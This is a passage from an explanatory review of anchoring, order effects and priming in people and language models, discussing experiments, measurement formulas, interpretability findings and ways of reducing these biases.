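The comparison is loose in any case, because the people and the models answered different questions. Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the spread of people's unaided guesses, while SynAnchors places its anchors between half and twice the true value. For the amount of water used to grow the world's avocados, the true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. Moving towards either number would be reasonable for someone with no idea of the answer. Some SynAnchors questions have no true answer, such as how much the model would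 be willing to pay for a cinema ticket.

Huang and colleagues also chose facts that the models were unlikely to have learned, because an anchor shouldn't change an answer that a model has learned. That makes sense for studying how anchoring works, but the 22% to 61% range doesn't measure how often a stray number would change the answer to an ordinary question.

Jacowitz and Kahneman's index keeps its sign, so a negative value means that people moved away from the anchor. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value for each question before averaging, because some models moved the wrong way on a few questions. If a model has an index of 0.4 on one question and −0.4 on another, the signed average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 0.4. Random differences between the two medians also raise the average, since they no longer cancel out. The range of 0.28 to 0.62 therefore overstates how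 far the models moved *towards* the anchors, by an amount that depends on how often they moved the other way. The threshold of 0.4 lowers the percentages, because it excludes questions on which the anchors reliably produce an index of, say, 0.3.

The measure for irrelevant numbers has a similar weakness. It takes the absolute difference between an answer with the number and an answer without it, so random variation between runs raises the figure, as does a shift away from the anchor. With 100 pairs, a small but real shift can be statistically significant even if most of the 20% comes from random variation. This would inflate the figure most for weak models, whose answers usually vary more, so part of the wide gap between small and large models may be an artefact.

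### Models released in 2026

All the models in the SynAnchors study date from 2025 or earlier. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was always the correct answer multiplied by 1.5, and the low anchor was the correct answer divided by 1.5. In one condition, Jhang described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the correct answer was higher or lower than it.

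Jhang's version of the index keeps its sign and uses logarithms, so that it measures proportional change:

[ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The anchors differ by a factor of 2.25. An index of 1 would mean that the estimates did too.

Both new models had small average indices for random numbers, and the effect was not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 5.5. By contrast, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025 run without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates after the high anchor were more than double those after the low one. Gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model also from 2025, had an index of 0.04, a difference of about 3%.

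It would be easy to conclude that the problem has gone away in current models. But in pilot tests GPT-6.1 Sol already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance test for it. A person who knows how many fjords Norway has will not be anchored either. The result shows that random numbers do little harm to these models on factual questions of this difficulty, and leaves open what happens with a forecast or a valuation, where there is nothing to look up. (Xiao and Yu, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), report large "anchoring" effects in other 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, but they use the word for the order of search results.)

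### Where an anchor acts inside a model

Researchers can examine the inner workings of a language model in ways that aren't possible with a person, and several have tried to find out how an anchor in the prompt affects the answer.

The simplest method is to read the model's probabilities instead of its answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% on variants of the United Nations question. The probability-weighted average of those answers gives the model's expected estimate without repeated runs. This estimate rose with the higher anchor in most cases, but by very different amounts across the six models. The largest model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023.

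Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each probability. The prompt has four parts: the scene with the wheel, the comparison, the final question and the anchor itself. Leaving out parts in every combination gives 16 prompts, or eight pairs that differ only in whether the anchor is there. The average change in log-probability across those eight pairs is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure borrowed from the theory of voting power:

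β = (1/8) Σ [log *P*(answer | *S* and anchor) − log *P*(answer | *S*)]

where *S* runs over the eight combinations of the other parts. One might expect models whose estimates moved more to show a larger change in this value between the low and high anchor, but often they did not. One reason may be that the method creates some strange prompts. With the anchor removed, the model reads that the wheel "landed on" nothing, and it may respond to the broken sentence as much as to the missing number.

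This kind of attribution shows which part of the input matters, but not what happens between input and output. To study that, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers first recorded all the activations for a normal prompt. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens of interest, which disrupted the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activations for one token at one layer. If the output probabilities move back towards their normal values, those activations carried information the answer depended on.

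The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the earlier layers, and not much more than the subject of the question did. The model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered, which suggests that the model was not anchoring on its earlier answer, at least on the ten questions tested.

This evidence may be too weak to support Huang and colleagues' description of anchoring as "shallow". In this kind of model, later tokens copy information from earlier ones from layer to layer. Once the final token has copied the number 2,500, restoring the activation at the number's original position will have no effect, even if the number still affects the computation elsewhere.

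Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections instead. They turned 100 estimation questions from earlier studies of people into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, among them the true value, the low anchor and the high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and in the control version a string of Xs replaced the number. For each version they measured

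*m* = score of the correct option − score of the option equal to the anchor

where the scores are what the model turns into probabilities. In all four models, seeing the number lowered *m*.

They then ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each contributed to that drop. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept only the top-ranked connections as they were, and overwrote everything else with values from the anchored run. The share of the difference that the kept connections *C* preserve is

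faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

A score of 1 means those connections account for the whole effect. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections scored 0.92 for low anchors. Mostly the same connections were involved for low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% were common to both, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. So the model does not have separate mechanisms for lowering and raising its answers.

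The location of the important connections was less stable. They started in early layers in the Llama models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in middle and late layers in the Qwen models. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also changed which connections mattered. When Owusu and colleagues tested the most important connections from the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B in the untuned version, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.29. Anyone who wanted to remove anchoring by editing these connections would have to find them again after each round of training.

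All four models have seven or eight billion weights and date from 2024, and there are no comparable results for a model released in 2026. The results also depend on the multiple-choice format. With nine options, the tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions, but with two options it did so on only 2%. Because the anchor is one of the options, a model that slightly preferred any number it had just read would produce the same scores as one whose estimate had shifted, but this repetition would be much simpler than the human effect.

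These methods are even less informative about whether models anchor for the same reason as people. Both human theories describe a process between seeing the number and giving the estimate, either a search that stops too soon or a biased choice of which facts to recall. A map of connections shows the route from the number to the answer, but not what the model computes along the way. A test of selective accessibility in a model would have to check whether an anchor of 3,000 kilometres makes facts about long rivers more active inside it, and whether those facts then drive the estimate. None of these experiments attempted this. Huang and colleagues offer selective accessibility only as a partial analogy, and Valencia-Clavijo says that the results don't imply a human mechanism.

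Some behavioural evidence suggests that anchoring in language models does not closely match anchoring in people. Selective accessibility requires a comparison, and the slot-machine sentences don't contain one. The smaller models' answers shifted anyway, so the shift probably had another cause.

### Prompts and reasoning as remedies

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried telling GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the number, along with several other prompts meant to reduce anchoring. They took 62 questions from an experiment in which people playing a forecasting game predicted things such as share prices and temperatures. Every prompt included a background fact, and some added a low or high hint. They ran each version 30 times.

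The answers moved in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. On one question the hints were 600 apart, and GPT-4's answers moved by about 123, GPT-4o's by 317 and GPT-3.5's by 399. Lou and Sun call this bias, but many of their hints were relevant evidence, such as Tesla's low and high last Tuesday for a question about its share price next Tuesday.

Telling the models to ignore the hint was not enough to solve the problem, and neither was asking them to reason step by step, think about general principles first, or reflect on their answer. Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from many angles instead, so that no single one dominates. This can work because a low number and a high number push the estimate in opposite directions, so supplying both can bring it back to the middle. But the model remains just as sensitive to each number, and the user must already know roughly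 where the middle is.

Huang and colleagues got similarly poor results when they tried to reduce anchoring in two small models. Llama-3.1-8B was anchored on 35% of questions at baseline, 37% when asked to think carefully, 38% when asked to reconsider its answer, and 51% when given some background knowledge. Their example of background knowledge is the number of households in the UK, which could itself act as an anchor.

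Their most successful prompt told the model to set its own criteria for a good answer, as if nobody had mentioned a reference value, and to reason from those criteria before answering. It cut the share of two-step questions with anchored answers from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. On questions with an irrelevant number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Perhaps a prompt about reference values draws attention to a number the model would otherwise have ignored.

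Huang and colleagues see reasoning as the most promising remedy, partly because of this result and partly because their two reasoning models were the least anchored. But those two models are also far larger than most of the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used a better design. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in 2025, with and without reasoning, and compared DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with their non-reasoning siblings. The test covered six biases across 30 business decisions, five of which tested anchoring. Reasoning made no reliable difference. The average bias was 0.03 higher with reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, well within chance.

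Bias also did not fall when the models were allowed to reason for longer. This evidence is limited, because the models did not always use the extra tokens. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The experiment therefore can't rule out that much longer reasoning would reduce bias.

When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, though with so few questions the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Huang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it wasn't anchored. The two findings are compatible, because a model's tendency to mention numbers it relies on doesn't show what happens when it is told to mention them.

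Some methods for reducing anchoring increase it in models that had little to begin with. Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This reduced the index for random anchors from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which answers an anchor will change. Owusu and Feldman, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), found that a model can keep its answer despite an anchor when it is confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence move even when they are accurate. Confidence here means how strongly the probabilities favour one answer before the anchor appears. If they are spread evenly over several answers, a small shift is enough to change which answer is most probable. Resisting an anchor is therefore not evidence that an answer is correct, and training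 that makes a model more confident could reduce anchoring without improving its knowledge. Post-training does change the effect, but not in a consistent direction. In the circuit experiments by Owusu and colleagues, the tuned Qwen model moved further towards both anchors than the untuned one, while the tuned Llama model moved further towards low anchors and less far towards high ones.

The most reliable remedy for anchoring is to remove the number. In the two-step procedure, it appears only in the first exchange, so asking the second question in a new session is enough. The user also has to delete the number from the slot-machine prompts, because it is in the prompt itself.

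## The order in which evidence and options are presented

A user can delete a stray number from a prompt, but a list of findings has to come in some order, and pasting it into a new session keeps that order. Most of the model experiments below used a single fresh prompt, so there was no earlier conversation to clear.

### Primacy and recency in people

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read students a list of traits describing a person and asked them what the person was like. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. The students who heard "intelligent" first formed a better impression of the person. Psychologists use "primacy" for extra weight given to what comes first and "recency" for extra weight given to what comes last.

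Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones, so that stubbornness looks like conviction in someone already described as intelligent. Anderson and Hubert (1963), in *Effects of Concomitant Verbal Recall on Order Effects in Personality Impression Formation*, found that the early words lost their advantage when they also asked people to recall the words. This suggests instead that people normally pay less attention as a list goes on.

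Other experiments found recency. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to predict which effect would appear when. Their belief-adjustment model treats the current belief as an anchor that each new item shifts:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of belief after item *k*, from 0 to 1, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly the person thinks the item counts for or against the claim. *R* is the point of comparison. If people ask only whether an item supports the claim, *R* is 0 and *s* runs from −1 to +1. The weight *w*ₖ depends on the direction of the evidence:

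- for evidence against the claim, *w*ₖ = *α* × *S*ₖ₋₁
- for evidence in favour, *w*ₖ = *β* × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁)

where *α* and *β* measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. The stronger a belief already is, the more a given piece of contrary evidence lowers it.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1, and someone who starts at 0.5 reads one item worth +0.5 and another worth −0.5. If the favourable item comes first, she rises to 0.75 and then falls by 0.75 × 0.5, ending at about 0.38. If the unfavourable item comes first, she falls to 0.25 and then rises by 0.75 × 0.5, ending at about 0.63. In both cases, she ends up leaning towards the item she read last. With equally strong evidence on each side, Bayes' rule would have returned her to 0.5 in either order.

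That calculation assumes that she revises her belief after every item. If she gives only one judgement at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn suppose that she anchors on the first item and makes a single adjustment for all the rest together, which favours primacy. When the items are complicated, people have to work through them one at a time anyway, so recency returns. In long series, people become less responsive to new items, which pushes towards primacy. For evidence that points both ways, the predictions are:

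| Evidence | Judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short list, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long list | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

Asch's experiment used a short list of simple words and asked for one judgement at the end, and Hogarth and Einhorn's model correctly predicts primacy under those conditions. But they developed the model partly to explain earlier results like this one, so the predictions they tested afterwards are stronger evidence for it.

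### Asch's lists given to language models

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the trait lists for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He generated 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three good ones and the other with the three bad ones.

When shown both candidates and asked to choose one to interview, GPT-4o picked the candidate whose good traits were listed first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini picked each equally often. Claude refused every time, on the grounds that the two candidates had the same characteristics in a different order.

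Hämäläinen then asked for a separate 1-to-5 rating of each candidate. This is closer to Asch's design, in which nobody heard both lists.

| Model | Same rating | Higher with good traits first | Higher with bad traits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.5% | 1.5% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% |

When the ratings differed, all three models usually preferred the candidate whose good traits came last. This is recency, the opposite of what Asch found in people. GPT-4o also reversed its own preference between the two tasks. Claude had recognised that the order made no difference when it could see both descriptions, but it still gave different ratings to 22.5% of the pairs when it saw them one at a time. (Random variation between runs would account for some of these differences, but hardly for Gemini's 59% against 1.5%.)

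All three models are now old, and a list of six adjectives is an unrealistic basis for a hiring decision. Newer experiments use evidence about questions with known answers.

### Sequences of scientific evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Each prompt listed results from related experiments, and the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

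To test for order effects, the researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order. The researchers compared the model's belief when the strong result came first with its average belief for the three later positions. They measured the difference in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of odds, so one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column of the table converts each difference into the probability the model would give with the strong result first, if it would give 50% with that result later.

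| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Ibis0 is a set of models the researchers made by training Qwen3 further to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text. Every effect in the table except GPT-5.6 Sol's is statistically distinguishable from zero.

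These effects are small. The largest shifts a 50% probability by less than six percentage points, and the two commercial models show no primacy. The direction also differs between language models that read the same prompts. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy or recency from the task, so it can't explain that difference unless the language models handle the task differently.

Igoe and colleagues report averages over 768 cases, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twice as wide as for Claude Opus 5. This may mean that the order affected individual cases in both directions, or just that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were noisier. For the Ibis0 version without reasoning, the strong result had about as much influence in last place as in first, and less in between, so comparing only the first and last places would have missed the effect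 of order.

Letting the model write out its reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. In Ibis0 this turned a small primacy effect into a small recency effect. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, where the interval only just excludes zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a model can be unaffected by order and still judge badly. Its probabilities were not significantly better than assigning 50% every time, although it ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well. The classifier had the best overall accuracy score of all the models but also the largest primacy effect.

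In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere without writing out their reasoning. Engineers use such predictions to decide which experiment to run next. Lei and Cooper revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. They did the same with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this problem.

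The Gaussian process has to finish in the same state whatever the order. With a fixed measure of similarity between points, its best prediction at a new location *x* is

prediction(*x*) = **k**(*x*) **K**⁻¹ **y**

where **y** lists the observed values, **k**(*x*) lists how similar *x* is to each observed point, and **K** records how similar the observed points are to one another. Swapping two observations swaps the matching entries in all three, and the result is the same. The language models had no such guarantee, and their final predictions depended on the order.

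The order of the points also affected the language models' confidence. New points that agree with the old ones can only reduce the number of curves that fit, and the Gaussian process became steadily more certain. But the language models' confidence first fell and then recovered, and it fell later when the least informative points came first. Lei and Cooper give no single figure for how far the final answers differed, and they tested models such as GPT-4o, so the study is better evidence that order can matter than of how much it matters in current models.

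### Choosing between two answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. If the model favours whichever answer comes first, a system can win the comparison because its answer was shown first.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most runs on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). An unbiased judge would produce a split at least that uneven about 2.4% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 questions (59%), which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.458).

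With only 29 questions, a judge that truly favoured the first answer 60% of the time would produce a significant result in roughly one study in eight. The second result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1-mini is unbiased. The two counts also differ by only four questions, so they don't show that either judge is better.

Yagubyan says that the experiment randomised the order from run to run, but also uses "A" ambiguously, both for one of the two answers and for whichever came first. If the counts refer to a particular answer, they could reflect a preference for that answer instead of for its position. The judges also scored the answers separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which is some evidence against this explanation.

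Position may have mattered here because the judges scored the answers about equally but usually had to name a winner. When scores are that close, even a slight preference for the first position could decide the result. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, so the effect is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better.

### Documents that disagree

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, on prompts that each contained two short documents with different recommendations. In one example, the model has to choose between an older official guideline that recommends "Agile" and a newer team update that recommends "Waterfall".

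Swapping the documents is not enough to measure the effect of position properly, because the model may simply like one of the words. Fitch therefore used four versions of each prompt and measured *e*, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile", in each:

| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Older, "Agile" | Newer, "Waterfall" |
| *e*₂ | Newer, "Waterfall" | Older, "Agile" |
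| *e*₃ | Older, "Waterfall" | Newer, "Agile" |
| *e*₄ | Newer, "Agile" | Older, "Waterfall" |

position effect = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄) / 4

source effect = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄) / 4

"Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4, so a negative position effect means the model favours the first document. A general preference for the word adds the same amount to all four versions, so it cancels out.

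The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but the effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.884 depending on the wording. If the model were otherwise undecided, it would choose the first document's recommendation over its rival 54% of the time under the weakest effect and 71% under the strongest. The effect was strongest when the documents had neutral labels and were identical apart from the recommended word, which left the model almost nothing except order to choose by. Neither choice is correct in that condition. A good answer would report the disagreement, but the test allowed only a choice between the two words.

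When the documents described themselves as an official guideline and a recent update, the source effect was about four times the position effect. Both effects were measured on only 13 pairs of project-management words and one small model. Fitch warns against quoting any single number for the advantage of coming first, because rewording the same disagreement changes that advantage about fivefold.

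Ma (2025) used longer documents and a less artificial task in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one opposed and one neutral. It summarised each set in all six possible orders. Its instructions were to write a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly.

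The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, according to BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores. However, it had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and whether the articles supported the summary's statements, after correction for the number of tests. A reader might not notice a difference that appears on only one of three measures.

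The preference may also be partly reasonable. Search engines put the most relevant result first, and newspapers put the most important facts at the top, so a model trained on such material could learn to give early text more weight. Nothing in Ma's prompt indicated that the order was arbitrary.

### Evidence that position matters little

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, report that order effects were negligible in a much larger test. They gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflected the values of different parts of the world. They mainly wanted to know which values the models preferred, so they arranged the answers in a Latin square, where each answer appears equally often in each position.

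The effect of position, measured with Cramér's *V*, ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 across the ten kinds of answer. *V* is 0 if the models choose from every position equally often and 1 if they always choose from the same one, and values below 0.10 conventionally count as negligible.

But for nine of the ten kinds, models chose the answer more often than expected when it came first. The highest rate was 15.6%, compared with 10% by chance. With ten options, Cramér's *V* can stay low even when one position has a clear advantage. If the first option received 15.6% of the choices and the other nine shared the rest equally, *V* would be only 0.06. Combining the 17 models could also hide opposite preferences among them.

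Rahman and Salam call the effect "negligible", which is fair for their purpose because their balanced design keeps position from distorting the comparison of values. The effect would matter more if one answer were always listed sixth. It was weakest for the Nordic answers, which every model chose most often, and strongest for the unpopular Eastern European ones. Like the judge and document experiments, this suggests that position matters most when the model has no strong preference.

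Order can affect people more than models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with people in a similar experiment from 2006. The models recommended songs after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. The songs were listed either in random order or with the most popular first. Sorting the list by popularity increased the models' average departure from their independent choices by about 65% in 12 of the 13 models. The models departed about nine times as far as people did when the order was random, but only four times as far when the list was sorted, so sorting must have increased people's departure nearly fourfold.

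This comparison is rough because the people and the models chose among different songs, and the human experiment changed the page layout along with the order. A sorted list also shows which songs are popular, so following it is not purely a response to position. Still, the models' greater overall tendency to follow the crowd doesn't mean they were more sensitive to a song's position.

### Why the first item can count for more

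Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time. In these models, a process called attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, and a rule called causal masking prevents it from drawing on later ones.

If a prompt contains finding A followed by finding B, the model can take A into account when it processes B, but not B when it processes A. It can draw on both when it answers, but by then A may have influenced everything after it. Asch explained primacy in people similarly. He thought that early words change the meaning of later ones.

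Masking makes a model treat the two findings unequally, but training determines the effect of that unequal treatment. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Each model read a list of 64 words. When it had to recall all the words in any order, it tended to start from the beginning, but when it had to recall only the last few, it did better on words near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end better than the middle, as people often do.

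The recency effect makes sense because the task rewarded remembering recent words. The primacy effect is more surprising, since recalling the whole list rewards every position equally. To test whether reading in one direction caused it, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same task. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads in one direction, showed strong primacy. T5, which reads its input in both directions before writing, was about equally likely to start recalling from any position in the list.

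They also examined attention sinks, the first few tokens to which many models direct a large share of their attention even when those tokens mean very little. Disrupting this pattern removed the primacy effect and made the models worse at recalling the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few words. So the extra attention to the beginning seems to help with this kind of task, and simply removing it could do harm.

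These experiments measure which words a small model recalls, but a model can recall a finding perfectly and still give it too little weight. T5 and the recurrent network also differ in more than reading direction. Causal masking can't fully explain the results in larger models, because Qwen3 has the same mask with and without reasoning, yet the size of its primacy effect differs. Written reasoning may help because the model can restate an early finding after reading the later ones, but none of these studies tested that directly.

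### Averaging over different orders

If the order of the findings carries no information, a user can remove its effect by asking the question in several orders and averaging the answers. She first separates the evidence into items that make sense in any order. Then she writes one prompt for each order and runs each in its own session. Finally, she averages the probabilities or, better, the log-odds. For *n* items the result is

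average = (1/*n*!) × sum of the model's answers over all *n*! orders

where *n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Reordering the original list can't change this average, because it includes every order already.

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical. Two items need two prompts and three need six, as in Ma's experiment, but ten need 3,628,800. Rotating the list so that each item appears once in each position takes only ten prompts for ten items. However, each item still follows the same neighbour whenever it isn't first, so rotation won't remove effects that depend on which item comes just before another.

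Another option is to average the answers over a random sample of orders. Randomising turns the effect of order into noise, which averaging reduces. If answers vary between orders with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average over *m* random orders has a standard error of *σ*/√*m*.

The simplest way to control for order with a model judge is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdict changes. This may not require extra runs, because a single run is unreliable anyway. Yagubyan found that 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question, and that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50 runs. Someone already planning a dozen runs can put each answer first in half of them.

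Averaging doesn't reduce errors that are the same in every order, which is why the doctor in the earlier example still ended up at 63% instead of 67%. It also can't combine summaries or other long texts, and it is a mistake when the order matters, as in a patient's history. There, the user should at least include dates in the text so that shuffling doesn't lose the order of events.

### Training a model to update like Bayes' rule

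Developers could instead try to make the model itself less sensitive to order. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user, then learned which one she preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model had to work out how much she cared about each.

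The ideal reasoner starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of any preferences that would have favoured a different flight. It then recommends the new flight with the highest average value under those probabilities. The language model learned to copy these recommendations, including those that were wrong because the reasoner did not yet know enough. A comparison model learned the user's true choices instead.

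The main tests used versions of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. The model trained on the Bayesian recommendations agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model scored close to the 33% expected by chance. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds, neither trained model's accuracy changed significantly.

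Bayesian training produced a model whose accuracy held up when the order changed, but so did training on the true choices. The result doesn't show that each recommendation stayed the same, because a model could change its answer in many individual cases while its overall accuracy stayed level. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the models on the kind of flight problem used in training, so there is no evidence here that the models would be unaffected by the order of findings in a patient's notes.

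Igoe and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about expecting that. They also trained a model to give accurate probabilities, and the effect on primacy depended on how the model gave its answer. When the trained model wrote its probability as text without reasoning, primacy fell from 0.69 decibans to 0.18. The classifier, which learned from the same biological evidence, showed a larger primacy effect than the original model.

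## Priming and mental set

In most of the order experiments, the shuffled material was relevant to the question. Earlier material can affect an answer even when it is irrelevant, as in many cases of priming. It can also teach a method that later stops being the best one, which produces what psychologists call a mental set.

### Three effects called priming

People recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971), Meyer and Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters and asked whether both were words. They answered about 85 milliseconds sooner for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones. Many later experiments have confirmed this effect, called word priming.

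People also reuse sentence structures they have just heard, an effect called structural priming. In *Syntactic Persistence in Language Production*, Bock (1986) had people repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture. They were more likely to describe it with a passive sentence if they had just repeated one. This finding has also replicated well.

The third effect, in which incidental cues change social behaviour, has a much worse replication record. Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996) that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences with words about old age. Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with infrared sensors in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) and found no slowing. In a second experiment, people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. The large replication by Klein and colleagues that confirmed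 anchoring did not find that a picture of the American flag makes people more conservative, or that a picture of money makes them more supportive of the existing social system.

Some priming effects may not exist in people, so there is little point in asking whether models share them. Word priming is robust, but researchers measure it in people by reaction time, which has no clear counterpart in a language model because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word. Structural priming allows the fairest comparison, because the outcome for both people and models is a choice between sentences.

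### Priming measured by probability

Researchers measure structural priming in a model by comparing the probability of a target sentence after two different earlier sentences, or primes:

priming effect = log *P*(target | prime with the same structure) − log *P*(target | prime with the other structure)

Suppose the target sentence is "The teacher gave the boy a book". The prime "The chef sent the guest a meal" has the same structure, and the prime "The chef sent a meal to the guest" has the alternative structure. If the target is twice as probable after the first prime as after the second, the priming effect is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied this kind of test to about 1.3 million pairs of sentences and found structural priming in models built on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

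A sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so researchers can also see which tokens produce the effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) did this for Llama-2 and other models. The effect was most consistent from the start of the second noun phrase, which is "a book" in the example. Unlike in experiments with people, priming was much stronger when the prime and target shared a preposition. For one type of shared word, the increase appeared only at that word. Some of the models' structural priming may therefore be repetition of words.

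Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested word priming in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. BERT gave a word a higher probability after a related word than after an unrelated one, mainly when the rest of the sentence provided few clues. The position effects in the last section were also strongest when the model had few other clues. When the sentence already pointed strongly to the word, a related prime could make it less probable. The models in all three studies are much weaker than current ones.

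### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

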